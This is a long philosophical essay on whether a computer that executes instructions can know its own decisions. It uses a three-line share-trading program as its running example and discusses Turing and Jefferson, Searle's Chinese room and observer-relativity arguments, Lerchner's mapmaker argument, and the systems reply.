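# Can a computer that executes instructions know its own decisions?

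## The question and a trading program as its example

Computers approve loans and buy shares, and people readily say that the machines decide to do so. Whether anything in such a machine knows what it has decided is a question for the philosophy of mind and for epistemology, the study of knowledge. The question is nearly as old as the electronic computer, and a neurosurgeon and a mathematician at the University of Manchester were already arguing about it in 1949. A computer only carries out very simple instructions, one after another, and none of them is about loans or shares, so if the machine contains any knowledge of a decision, it is hard to say where.

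### One purchase at three levels

A program of three lines is enough to show the problem, and small enough to inspect completely.

```
if price < 100 and cash >= 50 * price:
    cash = cash - 50 * price
    buy(50)
```

The program buys 50 shares if the share price is below 100 and the account holds enough cash. Suppose the price is 98 and the account holds 6,000. Fifty shares cost 4,900, so both conditions hold and the program places the order, leaving 1,100 in the account.

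A processor cannot run that text directly. It has an instruction set, a fixed list of elementary operations such as load, compare, jump and store. Another program, called a compiler, must first translate the text into these operations. For an invented but fairly typical processor, the translation might look like the one below. The price is at position 200 in memory and the cash is at position 201. R1, R2 and R3 are registers, small slots inside the processor, and the flag is a single bit that the compare instruction sets to 1 when the first number is smaller than the second.

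| Step | Instruction | What happens in this run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load R1 from position 200 | R1 holds 98 |
| 2 | Compare R1 with 100 | Flag becomes 1 |
| 3 | Jump to step 11 unless the flag is 1 | No jump |
| 4 | Multiply R1 by 50, result to R2 | R2 holds 4,900 |
| 5 | Load R3 from position 201 | R3 holds 6,000 |
| 6 | Compare R3 with R2 | Flag becomes 0 |
| 7 | Jump to step 11 if the flag is 1 | No jump |
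| 8 | Subtract R2 from R3 | R3 holds 1,100 |
| 9 | Store R3 at position 201 | Position 201 holds 1,100 |
| 10 | Send 50 down output line 7 | The order leaves |
| 11 | Stop | |

The program's decision, if it can be called one, consists of two jumps it did not take. The mathematician Alan Turing already described this kind of conditional jump in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The instruction sends the machine to position 6707 for its next order if position 4505 contains 0, and otherwise lets it continue in sequence. In the same paper, an order to add two numbers is just the number 6809430217, whose last two digits specify addition.

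One level further down, the description no longer includes numbers either. In binary notation 98 is 01100010 and 100 is 01100100, and the processor holds each as a row of voltages, high for 1 and low for 0. It compares them by feeding both rows into a circuit of transistors, which sets the voltage on one more wire, the flag, to high or low. Even this description is simplified. Turing remarked that everything in such a machine really moves continuously, and that it is "a convenient fiction" that a switch is definitely on or definitely off.

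So there are three accounts of one event, each complete in its own terms. Philosophers and computer scientists call these levels of description, which describe the same system in different vocabularies. The computer scientist Allen Newell later built a theory on them. In everyday talk, "the program" can mean the program text, the chip or the process, but these are different things. The program text is the three lines above, which are the same on Monday as on Tuesday. The chip may run a thousand other programs in the same hour. The process is the program while it is running, with its current data. Only the process had 6,000 in it at the start and 1,100 at the end.

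If position 200 instead held the temperature of the water in a boiler, 98 degrees, in a program that checks whether the water has reached boiling point, step 2 would be the same instruction acting on the same bits and producing the same flag. The word "price" was in the program text to help the programmer, and the compiler replaced it with 200. The 98 is a price because of what fills position 200 and where line 7 leads, both of which lie outside the comparison. These connections may make it a price for the machine, or only for the people who laid the cable to the stock exchange.

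### Four things the machine might know

The question "Does the computer know what it is doing?" combines at least four questions, and the trading program does better on some of them than on others.

The share price is the strongest case for saying that the program knows something. A state inside the process rises and falls with the price, and the process uses that state to determine what it does next. Someone who says the program knows the price is 98 is at least referring to a real state.

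Knowing that it is buying is already harder. At step 10 the number 50 goes out on line 7, but nothing in the store classifies this as a purchase, or as something the process itself is doing rather than something happening elsewhere.

It is even harder for the program to know that it decided to buy, because the run destroys the evidence. Step 6 overwrites the flag that step 2 set. By step 11, the only change in the store is that 1,100 has replaced 6,000, and the same change would appear if somebody had withdrawn the money.

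The program had an immediate reason for buying and a more distant one. The immediate reason is that the price was below 100 and there was enough cash. The more distant reason is why the programmer chose 100. Perhaps the programmer thought the share was worth 120 and wanted a margin, but the eleven steps contain no trace of that thought. Douglas Hartree, a physicist who worked on early British computers, made this point more generally in 1949. In a passage reprinted in Gonçalves's *Can machines think?*, he wrote that the designer and the operator must do all the thinking beforehand, and that the machine can only follow their instructions exactly, even when those instructions involve "judgment".

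A programmer could try to close the last three gaps by adding a line that prints "I decided to buy because the price was below 100" after every order. In the run above, the printed sentence would be correct, if we allow the word "decided". But suppose someone later lowers the limit at step 2 to 99 and forgets to update the message. The program would still print the old reason, which would now be wrong. Something is missing from the sentence even when it is correct, and the philosophical account of knowledge gives a fair idea of what.

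### What knowledge adds to stored information

Many things store information, including a thermometer and a page of share prices that nobody will read again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on information quotes the logician J. Michael Dunn, who defines information as what remains of knowledge after one removes belief, justification and truth. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, uses a stricter definition that requires the data to be true. Position 200 in the trading program holds information under either definition.

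Knowledge requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the account that most discussions start from: a person knows that something is the case if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief has the right kind of support. The third condition is meant to exclude luck, and it is the difficult one. Bertrand Russell described someone who reads the time from a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. The belief is true and even seems reasonable, but it is not knowledge. The same accident can happen with the trading program. If the line from the exchange froze yesterday with 98 on it, and today's price happens to be 98, the number in position 200 is correct only by coincidence. Philosophers have offered many repairs to the third condition, but none has won general acceptance. Some replace justification with reliability,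 so that the belief must come from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Fred Dretske thought that this made better room for knowledge in animals, which do not justify what they believe. It makes room for machines in the same way, since a live price feed can be reliable without anyone having argued for it.

The printed reason falls short here because it matches the actual limit only if the programmer remembers to update it. If the programmer changes the limit and forgets the sentence, the program keeps printing the old reason.

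With a live feed, the trading program can meet the conditions of truth and support for the price, but it may not meet the condition of belief. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) restates five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models. The most permissive is Crispin Sartwell's, which counts any true belief as knowledge, even without support. Sartwell can leave out support because his standard for belief is demanding. In his view, nobody can hold one belief in isolation; to believe that a mathematical conjecture is true, a person must have other beliefs that bear on it. The trading program stores the price, 98, and almost nothing related to it. It has no state representing that shares can be sold again, or that a company stands behind them. By Sartwell's standard, it therefore believes nothing and knows nothing, though a program with many more connected states could meet that standard.

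In 1966, Colin Radford described a man who may know something without knowing that he knows it. In a quiz on English history, the man correctly gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks he is guessing. He also gets most of the other questions right, so he evidently learned the dates once and still remembers them. Radford concluded that the man knows the date without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two objections. The man may believe the date tacitly, or his answer may be too unsure to count as knowledge. If Radford is right that the man knows the date, a machine might likewise know the price of a share while knowing nothing about its own decisions.

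None of the conditions so far mentions consciousness. *Can AI Know?* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the traditional analysis must also accept that a system with no experience might have knowledge, and that anyone who rejects that conclusion must change the analysis. The philosopher Declan Smithies changes it. In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), he argues that all justification is based on conscious experience, so a zombie, an imaginary creature physically just like a person but without experience, could not know anything about the world. Howell, in a review of the book, suspects that this underrates zombies. He suggests that when people imagine removing consciousness, they also remove its functions, such as distinguishing what one sees from what one merely pictures. A true zombie would have some other state that performed those functions, and that state might support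 its beliefs just as well. Howell's objection seems strong, but it does not help show that the trading program knows anything, because the program has no such states. It does mean that a machine's lack of consciousness cannot settle whether it knows anything without an argument that knowledge requires consciousness.

### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

Geoffrey Jefferson thought, or came close to thinking, that it did settle the matter. He was professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where one of the first electronic computers was running, and on 9 June 1949 he addressed the Royal College of Surgeons on "The Mind of Mechanical Man". Crosthwaite's *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* quotes the passage in which Jefferson refused to accept that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and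 emotions that it felt. He added that it must "not only write it but know that it had written it".

The first demand is that feelings, and not "the chance fall of symbols", caused the machine to write the poem. The second is that the machine knows what it has done. In the trading example, the first corresponds to the reason for the order and the second to the fact of buying. A machine might conceivably satisfy either demand without the other.

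*The Times* reported the lecture and asked the Manchester laboratory for a response. Turing told the paper that he did not think one could "even draw the line about sonnets", and added that the best reader of a machine's sonnet would be another machine. He still took the lecture seriously. Gonçalves reports that Turing's surviving copy has two passages heavily marked in pencil, one of them the demand about the sonnet. Gonçalves also argues that Jefferson's challenge helped to move Turing from chess to conversation as the test of a thinking machine.

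The two men also met at a seminar in Manchester that October, where the philosopher Dorothy Emmet said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. In *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the surviving notes of the discussion, Turing answered with the example of an addition sum on a blackboard. When he does the sum, he consciously follows a method of adding, while his nerve cells follow rules of their own, of which he is not conscious. He said the two should be kept separate. He had just mentioned a distinction drawn by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi between following rules one knows about and following rules one knows nothing about. By that distinction, Turing knows the rules he follows and his nerve cells do not know theirs, although he could not do the sum without them.

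Turing replied in print in the 1950 paper. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, he argued, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man, and each person can be certain of only one mind. People avoid this, he wrote, by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then offered Jefferson a test that examiners already use on students they suspect of parroting. An examiner asks the sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day" in its first line. The machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call answers this good and sustained an easy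 contrivance.

The reply answers Jefferson's first demand better than his second. The line being discussed is Shakespeare's, and a well-read student could give all of those answers without having written any of it. The questions test whether the machine understands the poem, but not whether it knows that it wrote the poem or whether the reasons it gives had anything to do with the writing. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing says that a machine can be the subject of its own thought, since it might help to make up its own programs or predict the effect of changes in its own structure. He words this cautiously, writing that a machine's operations have a subject matter "at least to the people who deal with it".

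Readers on Jefferson's side were unpersuaded. *Can Machines Think?*, an early reply in the journal *Philosophy*, observed that if a machine said it had toothache, people would not take the words as they would from a human being, and might suppose "there was a gramophone record inside". Turing had anticipated this objection and answered that a recording cannot cope with unexpected questions. That seems right about his imagined poet, but the extra line in the trading program really is a recording, and one further question would reveal this. Turing and Jefferson discussed the question again on BBC radio in January 1952, and the Turing Digital Archive preserves the typescript under the title *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*

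Most of the argument since then falls into three positions. According to the observer view, whose best-known defender is the philosopher John Searle, the purchase of the fifty shares is a decision only for an external interpreter, a person outside the system who assigns meaning to its states, much as paper is money only because people treat it as money. According to the process view, the running process in a computer may know something even though no instruction or circuit does, just as a person knows which share they are buying although none of their neurons does. According to the ascription view, people outside the machine attribute knowledge or wants to it, and these attributions are true when they explain what the machine does.

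## The case that a program's decisions mean something only to people

The observer view rests mainly on two arguments that John Searle published ten years apart. The first is that a computer handles symbols without understanding what they mean. The second, stronger argument is that the machine contains no symbols at all until somebody chooses to treat its voltages as symbols.

### The man in the Chinese room

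In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate the hamburger, the program answers no. The answer isn't in the story, but the program has a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a machine literally understood the story.

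Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested that claim by imagining himself in the computer's place. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching marks in one batch to marks in another by shape alone and for choosing which marks to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the rules the program and his replies answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker.

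The people outside also give the man stories in English, and he answers questions about those too. To them, his answers in both languages are equally good. But in English he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only that one squiggle follows another. The man has the same marks and rules as a computer running the program. Searle concluded that if following the program does not make the man understand Chinese, running it does not make the computer understand Chinese either. Likewise, a computer asked for 2 plus 2 will print "4", but it does not know that "4" means 4.

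People had imagined humans working as machines before. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a chess program that Turing wrote for a "paper machine", a person following written instructions who need not know that the game is chess. It also describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

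The paper machine comes closest to a decision, because a chess move is a choice, and the person who writes it down did not make that choice. A clerk could carry out the trading program in the same way, using unfamiliar marks in place of its numerals and tables for comparing and multiplying them. At step 10 of the eleven, the clerk would push a slip through slot 7, which would buy fifty shares, without knowing that anyone had bought anything.

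Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, reduced the argument to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal. They handle symbols by shape, without regard to meaning.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Handling symbols by shape is not enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

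In philosophy, syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise, that syntax is not enough for semantics.

Searle concluded only that having the right program is not enough for a machine to think, which is a narrower claim than the one he is known for. He thought that brains are machines that think, and he left open whether something made of silicon could think too. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he rejected the idea that being made of transistors prevents a computer from being conscious. The most common reply to his argument, a version of the process view, is that the man is one part of a system and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, work outdoors and still know no Chinese.

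In the 1990 article, the man also gets bored and decides that the Chinese marks are moves in a chess game. A woman looking through the window decides that they are stock-market predictions. Searle asks which meaning the system has now, and answers that it has none of its own. The marks have only derived meaning, which users give them, as readers give meaning to words on a page. A thought has original meaning because it means something without anyone giving it a meaning.

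### Where the zeros and ones are

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer at least handles symbols. He withdrew that concession in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He said he should have seen the problem ten years earlier.

Searle begins his address by asking what makes an object a computer. The usual definition, which goes back to Turing, refers to 0s and 1s and rules for changing them, but the physical machine contains voltages. The philosopher Ned Block, whom Searle cites, describes a circuit in which 4 volts and 7 volts stand for the two digits, and adds that the assignment is only a convention. The circuit need not be electrical. Block describes one made of cats, mice and cheese, in which a cat straining at its leash pulls open a gate, and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested using trained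 pigeons.

Defenders of the computer model of the mind found this freedom unsurprising, since a carburettor can be brass or steel. Searle replied that a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which is why nobody proposes to build one out of pigeons. Two machines running the same program need not share any physical effect. They need only be open to the same reading as 0s and 1s. His second argument then runs:

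5. Computation is the handling of symbols according to rules.
6. Physics does not settle what counts as a symbol, or as the same symbol twice. That depends on somebody who treats physical states as symbols.
7. Therefore a physical system computes only relative to somebody who treats its states as symbols.

Even in the trading program, physically different things count as the "same symbol". Step 1 copies 98 from memory into a register. In many computers, the memory holds each bit as a charge on a capacitor, while the register holds it as a voltage in a loop of transistors. According to Searle, the charge and the voltage can both be a 1 because people use them that way, much as a coin and an entry in a bank's records can both be a dollar.

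The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we could explain a computer's work without an observer by breaking that work into smaller pieces. Multiplying six by eight becomes repeated addition, addition becomes operations on binary digits, and at the bottom a switch flips between 0 and 1. Each level, he thought, needs less intelligence than the one above, until none is left to explain. Searle objected that calling the switch's two positions 0 and 1 is already an interpretation. This causes no trouble for an ordinary computer, because the user supplies the interpretation.

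Searle also claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program's structure. Hilary Putnam had defended a similar claim with a theorem in 1988, and critics reply that the wall would not have responded correctly to a different input. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that this would not solve the problem, because a matching pattern is still not a computation. Similarly, explorers might find a rock shaped exactly like a chair, but it would not function as a chair until someone regarded it or used it as one. Preston notes that Searle considered this point more fundamental than the wall example.

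The sixth premise is the most disputable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey objects that a property can be absent from physics without depending on an observer. Physics has no term for hearts either, and Searle agrees that hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks of them. So Searle needs a reason to class symbols with chairs and not with hearts. The carburettor comparison gives him one, but only if the way one state of a running machine causes the next doesn't count as the right kind of physical effect.

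Searle repeated the argument in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, where he wrote that syntactic states "do not even exist except in the eyes of the beholder" (quoted in Endicott 2020, *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*). If so, they cannot cause anything. Yet people often explain what a computer does by citing its program. They might say, for instance, that a key has a certain effect because the machine is running one text editor and not another. In the 1990 address, Searle accepts these explanations but says that they refer only to the electronics and the intentions of the people who programmed the machine. Citing the program is like explaining why a novel begins with a sentence about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*.

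On this view, "The program bought because the price was below 100" describes both an event in the electronics and a person's reason. The electronics sent a signal down line 7, and the reason belongs to the programmer who chose 100. Because the program has no reason of its own, it can't know its reason for buying.

If only the Chinese room argument succeeds, the trading program does compare two numbers, but they mean nothing to it. If the second argument also succeeds, even the comparison exists only in people's interpretation of a voltage changing on a wire.

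### Watson, the calculator and the buyer

In 2011 a computer called Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. According to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, it won $77,147 and its opponents won $24,000 and $21,600. Searle responded in the *Wall Street Journal* with an article headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". In the article, which the blog post *Just FYI* reprints in part, he retells the Chinese room and sums it up as "Symbols are not meanings."

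The headline recalls Jefferson's demand that a machine should know it had written its sonnet. Searle's argument would still apply if an engineer had added a line that stored the result and printed "I won". The printed words would be one more string of symbols that meant something to the audience and nothing to Watson. By the same argument, the trading program's printed reason means nothing to the program, even if the programmer always keeps it up to date.

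Searle applied his second argument to knowledge in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a 2014 review of books by Luciano Floridi and Nick Bostrom. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes the central passage, in which Searle argues that when a person adds 2 and 2, the computation is "observer independent, intrinsic, original, and real". When a pocket calculator does the same sum, he argues, only the electrical changes are independent of observers, and the addition depends on somebody who can interpret them. In his 1990 address, Searle had explained the difference by saying that a person doing a calculation consciously follows the rule, which explains what the person writes, whereas a calculator only behaves as if it followed the rule.

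Searle's essay also dismissed the danger that superintelligent computers might rise up and kill people, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). His conclusion does not follow, because a machine without agency in his sense could still do harm, just as line 7 sends the order for fifty shares whether or not anything has decided to send it. But this mistake does not affect his claim about knowledge.

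The purchase is still real on the observer view. Money is observer-relative too, and Searle insisted that there are still objective facts about it. The program's purchase of fifty shares at 98 is an objective fact in the same sense, and anyone can check the account. Buying shares depends on human agreement even when a person does it, since there would be no shares without company law. But a person's decision to buy does not depend on agreement, and it has still been made if the broker mistakes the order for a typing error. But if nobody ever treated the program's output as an order, Searle would say that no decision had occurred.

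Floridi replied to the essay in a letter to The New York Review of Books, arguing that the division into observer-relative and observer-independent things was too crude. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the creature that eats it, but sand is never food. A train timetable similarly needs the right kind of message and the right kind of receiver. This correction seems fair, because people cannot turn any voltage they like into a share price, and the voltage at position 200 does follow the exchange. But it does not show that the program knows anything, and Floridi wrote in the same letter that digital systems can neither think nor know.

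Searle's two arguments say nothing yet about knowing a decision. For the fifty shares, the rest of the case could go like this:

8. To know that it has decided to buy, a system needs a state that means this to the system itself, and not only to somebody who reads the state.
9. If the program does not supply such a state, nothing else in a present-day computer does.
10. Therefore the computer does not know that it has decided to buy, and the purchase is a decision only for the people who interpret it.

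The conclusion follows if either of Searle's two arguments succeeds, so a critic has to answer both. Showing that symbols can acquire meaning from the way a program handles them would answer the Chinese room, but the critic would still have to show that computation is an ordinary physical fact and that its symbols exist without an observer.

The ninth premise has less support. In the *Scientific American* article, Searle grants that real computers give off heat and a humming noise, and that they could logically give off consciousness too. He calls this scientifically out of the question, but says he does not intend the Chinese room to refute it. He had also rejected the suggestion that cameras and motors could supply the missing meaning, since signals from a camera would be just more marks to the man in the room.

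### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who presents his conclusions as his own and not the company's, has tried to put the second argument on a firmer footing. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, starts from the standard account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. The physical system moves from state p to state p′ by the laws of physics. The computation moves from state A to state A′ by its own rules. The system implements the computation if a mapping, f, matches the two at both ends:

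f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

At step 2 of the trading program, p is a pattern of voltages in the processor, and p′ includes the new voltage on the flag wire. The mapping translates p as A, "98 and 100", and p′ as A′, "the first is smaller". Physics leads from p to p′, and the rule for comparing numbers leads from A to A′. The circuit implements the comparison because p translates to the rule's input and p′ to its output.

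The definition leaves open where f comes from. Lerchner argues that a "mapmaker", a living creature with experiences, has to supply it. He prefers this word to "observer", which could suggest someone who only looks at what is already there. The mapmaker first forms concepts by picking out what many experiences have in common, such as the concept of red from seeing many red things, and then assigns physical tokens to those concepts. On his account, the voltages are in the machine, but the abstract states and the mapping are in the mapmaker.

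Lerchner argues that a digital circuit cannot sort its own voltages into 0s and 1s. A transistor can settle at a stable 5 volts without anyone's help, which he calls discretization. But treating that state as the symbol "1", one member of a fixed set, requires a mapmaker. He calls this second step alphabetization. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it changes nothing in the computation, because the mapmaker has put both voltages under one symbol.

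That example proves less than Lerchner wants. If the next gate in the circuit responds the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, the circuit groups them together whatever anyone thinks. The mapmaker may then only be naming a group that the hardware has already formed.

The melody paradox is meant to show that this contribution still matters. Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Depending on the key that people use to read it, the sequence could be a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of stock prices or noise. A small invented case shows how this works:

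| Voltage, in order | Read as a tune | Read as the tune backwards | Read as share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | F | 101 |
| 3 | E | D | 103 |
| 2 | D | E | 102 |
| 4 | F | C | 104 |

Each column uses a consistent key, and nothing in the voltages favours one column over another. But the trick works partly because no voltage occurs twice. Lerchner illustrates the paradox with Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which opens with three Gs and an E flat. With one voltage for each note, the device would produce the same voltage three times and then a different one. A fixed key could still turn that into three equal share prices followed by a lower one, but not into the four notes backwards, because the repeated voltage would have to mean E flat the first time and G the next two times.

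The physical pattern therefore rules out many readings, but it does not determine whether the sequence is about notes or prices. That is the difference that matters for whether a program can know it has bought shares.

Lerchner also distinguishes vehicle causality, in which a symbol's physical properties cause something to happen, from content causality, in which its meaning does. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, regardless of what the voltage stands for. The machine would carry out exactly the same operations if its symbols referred to nothing, or to a boiler instead of a share. If a decision has to happen because of what something means, then no decision happens in the chip.

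A neuron also fires when a voltage crosses a threshold, so the same reasoning would imply that a person's belief that a share is cheap never causes the person to buy it. Lerchner avoids this conclusion by saying that a concept in a living creature is a physical state of that creature, so its content is not separate from its physical causes. But then the observation about gates no longer distinguishes computers from people, since it is equally true of neurons. The distinction depends instead on his claim that a physical state must come from experience to be a concept.

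Lerchner compares artificial minds with a graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis, which may model every step correctly but will never make any sugar. Searle made a similar point earlier about simulated rainstorms, which do not get anyone wet. The comparison is less clear for the trading program, because a program connected to the exchange really does buy shares. The argument works only if deciding is like making sugar rather than like buying shares, and the comparison gives no reason to think it is.

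### From experience to knowledge

Lerchner's conclusion is about experience. He holds that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation, and he rejects the view that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. Since computation already requires a conscious mapmaker, he argues, no amount of it can produce one. On his view, an artificial system might still be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, not its program.

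A conclusion about knowledge requires two more premises. The first is that nothing can know it has decided to buy without concepts of deciding and buying. The second, which Lerchner himself defends, is that nothing can have concepts without experience. He says that a program that groups pictures of red things has found a dense region in a space of numbers, but has no concept of red, because no experience of red holds the group together.

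The claim that concepts come from experience is plausible for red but less so for shares. People usually learn what a share is from explanations, and no particular experience is common to all shares. Lerchner could reply that people build new concepts out of old ones, as when they imagine a flying red whale, and that the parts of the concept of a share come from experiences of owning and paying. But a person blind from birth can know that a stop light is red without ever having seen red, so knowledge about something evidently does not require experience of it. If experience of some other kind is enough, Lerchner still has to explain why a large network of connected states, of the kind Sartwell requires for belief, could not make such knowledge possible without any experience at all.

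Searle holds that an unconscious mental state must be one that could in principle become conscious, which Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, calls the Connection Principle. The memory behind the answer of Radford's quiz contestant could become conscious, so it can count as a mental state. On this view, if nothing in the trading program could ever become conscious, the program has no mental states. If knowledge is a mental state, then the program knows neither its decision nor the price of the share.

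That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks reliable true belief is enough for knowledge. They can accept everything Lerchner says about experience and still hold that a machine knows the share price, provided some of its states are beliefs.

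## The case that the knower is the running process, as it is the person and not the neuron

A woman who buys fifty shares in a railway company knows which company she is investing in, though none of her neurons does. A neuron fires when the signals it receives from other neurons add up to enough, which has no more to do with railways than step 2 of the trading program has to do with the stock exchange. If none of the program's eleven instructions contains knowledge of a purchase, it doesn't follow that the running program knows nothing, because a search through the woman's neurons would find no such knowledge either.

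The mistaken argument is very short:

1. No part of the system knows which shares it is buying.
2. Therefore the system does not know which shares it is buying.

If the system is the woman, line 1 is true and line 2 is false, so line 2 does not follow from line 1 for any system. A whole can know something that none of its parts knows, just as a wall can be four metres long although none of its bricks is. The inference does hold for some other properties, such as being copper, since a wall with no copper parts isn't copper.

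The comparison with neurons removes one reason for denying that a running process knows things, but it gives no reason to think that any process does. A whole can lack a property that its parts also lack, as when neither a two-metre wall nor any of its bricks is four metres tall.

### From a mill to a gymnasium

Leibniz made a similar mistake in 1714. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged so that a visitor could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the forerunners of the Chinese room. Leibniz at least accepted what his argument implied about people, since he concluded that perception belongs to a simple substance and not to any machine or compound thing. Searle can't accept that conclusion, because he thinks that brains are machines and that they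 think.

The remark about neurons comes from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who were replying to another of Searle's stories. By the late 1980s some researchers had turned from programs that manipulate symbols by rules to networks of simple units that all work at once, somewhat like neurons. Searle thought these networks would understand no more than the programs had. He imagined a gymnasium full of people who don't know Chinese, organized into such a network. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) answered that the people's ignorance is irrelevant, since "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does".

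The Churchlands also worked out how many people the gym would need. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with around a thousand connections each, so one person for every neuron and a child running along every connection comes to at least 100 trillion people, or the populations of more than 10,000 earths. If somebody assembled them and copied the brain's pathways faithfully, the Churchlands thought it natural to assume that the result could think, though they did not claim to know that it would.

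The philosopher Margaret Boden would have corrected their wording. In her view, people understand English, and their brains only make this possible. This suggests that, in a computer, the running process corresponds to the woman and the chip to her brain.

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room understands nothing, but they rejected his premise that handling symbols by shape is never enough for meaning. They thought nobody was in a position to know that. To show how little a vivid scene can settle, they imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic has a man wave a magnet up and down in a dark room. This produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black, so the critic concludes that light must be something else. In fact, the man is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>,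 to produce waves that the eye can detect.

Searle's 1980 article contains part of an answer to the magnet story. He wrote that the formal properties of a program have no causal powers of their own except to produce the next stage when the machine is running. A moving magnet has physical effects that turned out to explain light, but on his view symbols have no such effects waiting to be discovered. That is a fair difference between the two cases, but the argument is about symbols and doesn't depend on the man in the room. The magnet story does succeed against anyone who concludes that the room lacks understanding merely because it seems to.

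The philosopher David Cole made the same point by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious and aware of being doused with chemicals and squirting them at its neighbours. He argued that the neurons would find it implausible that they were jointly producing an understanding of English. They would be wrong, so the man's opinion of what is going on in the Chinese room deserves little weight.

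### The man who memorizes the room

The systems reply, the most common reply to Searle, holds that the whole system understands Chinese. It applies the neuron argument to the room. The man is only the central processor, as Georges Rey put it, and the system also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols.

The answer that Searle gave, that the man could memorize everything and still know no Chinese, puts the whole system inside him. The reasoning runs like this:

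3. The man does not understand Chinese.
4. The system is now only a part of the man.
5. Therefore the system does not understand Chinese.

The neuron argument does not refute this, because the inference here goes the other way, from a whole that lacks understanding to a part that lacks it. A critic needs a case where a part can do something the whole person can't, and Jack Copeland offers one. Something in a cricketer's head solves the equations needed to catch the ball, though most cricketers could not solve them. The example helps, but a follower of Searle can reply that nothing in the cricketer really solves equations, and psychologists only describe it that way.

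John Haugeland objects to Searle's argument without relying on an example. Searle asks what it would be like to consciously carry out, in his own mind, the operations that are supposed to produce another mind. Haugeland replies that Searle would only be carrying out the operations, so what he understands belongs to a different level of description from what the resulting system understands.

Searle had foreseen a version of this, on which the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also said that his opponents were begging the question, because their only reason to think that anything in the man understands Chinese was that the right answers come out, and he was disputing that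 kind of evidence.

Searle was probably right that the systems reply begs the question, but he begged it too. The Chinese subsystem "knows only" about squiggles if it knows only what the man knows while working the rules, and this is the point in dispute. Shaffer, in a 2009 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, agrees that the familiar versions of the reply beg the question. According to Shaffer, a more modest version survives, which claims only that understanding could emerge from handling symbols in a complex enough way. If so, Searle has not ruled out that the system understands Chinese, though his critics have not shown that it does.

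Searle agreed that a brain can understand what no neuron understands, and he attributed this to what neurons physically cause. In another of his thought experiments, the man turns valves on a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the correct answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together should understand Chinese. He concluded that the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's firings but lack the causal powers needed for understanding, though he did not say which powers those were. The Churchlands objected that this leaves the question open, because an artificial mind would not need every property of a brain, such as its smell when it rots, and only research can establish which properties it does need.

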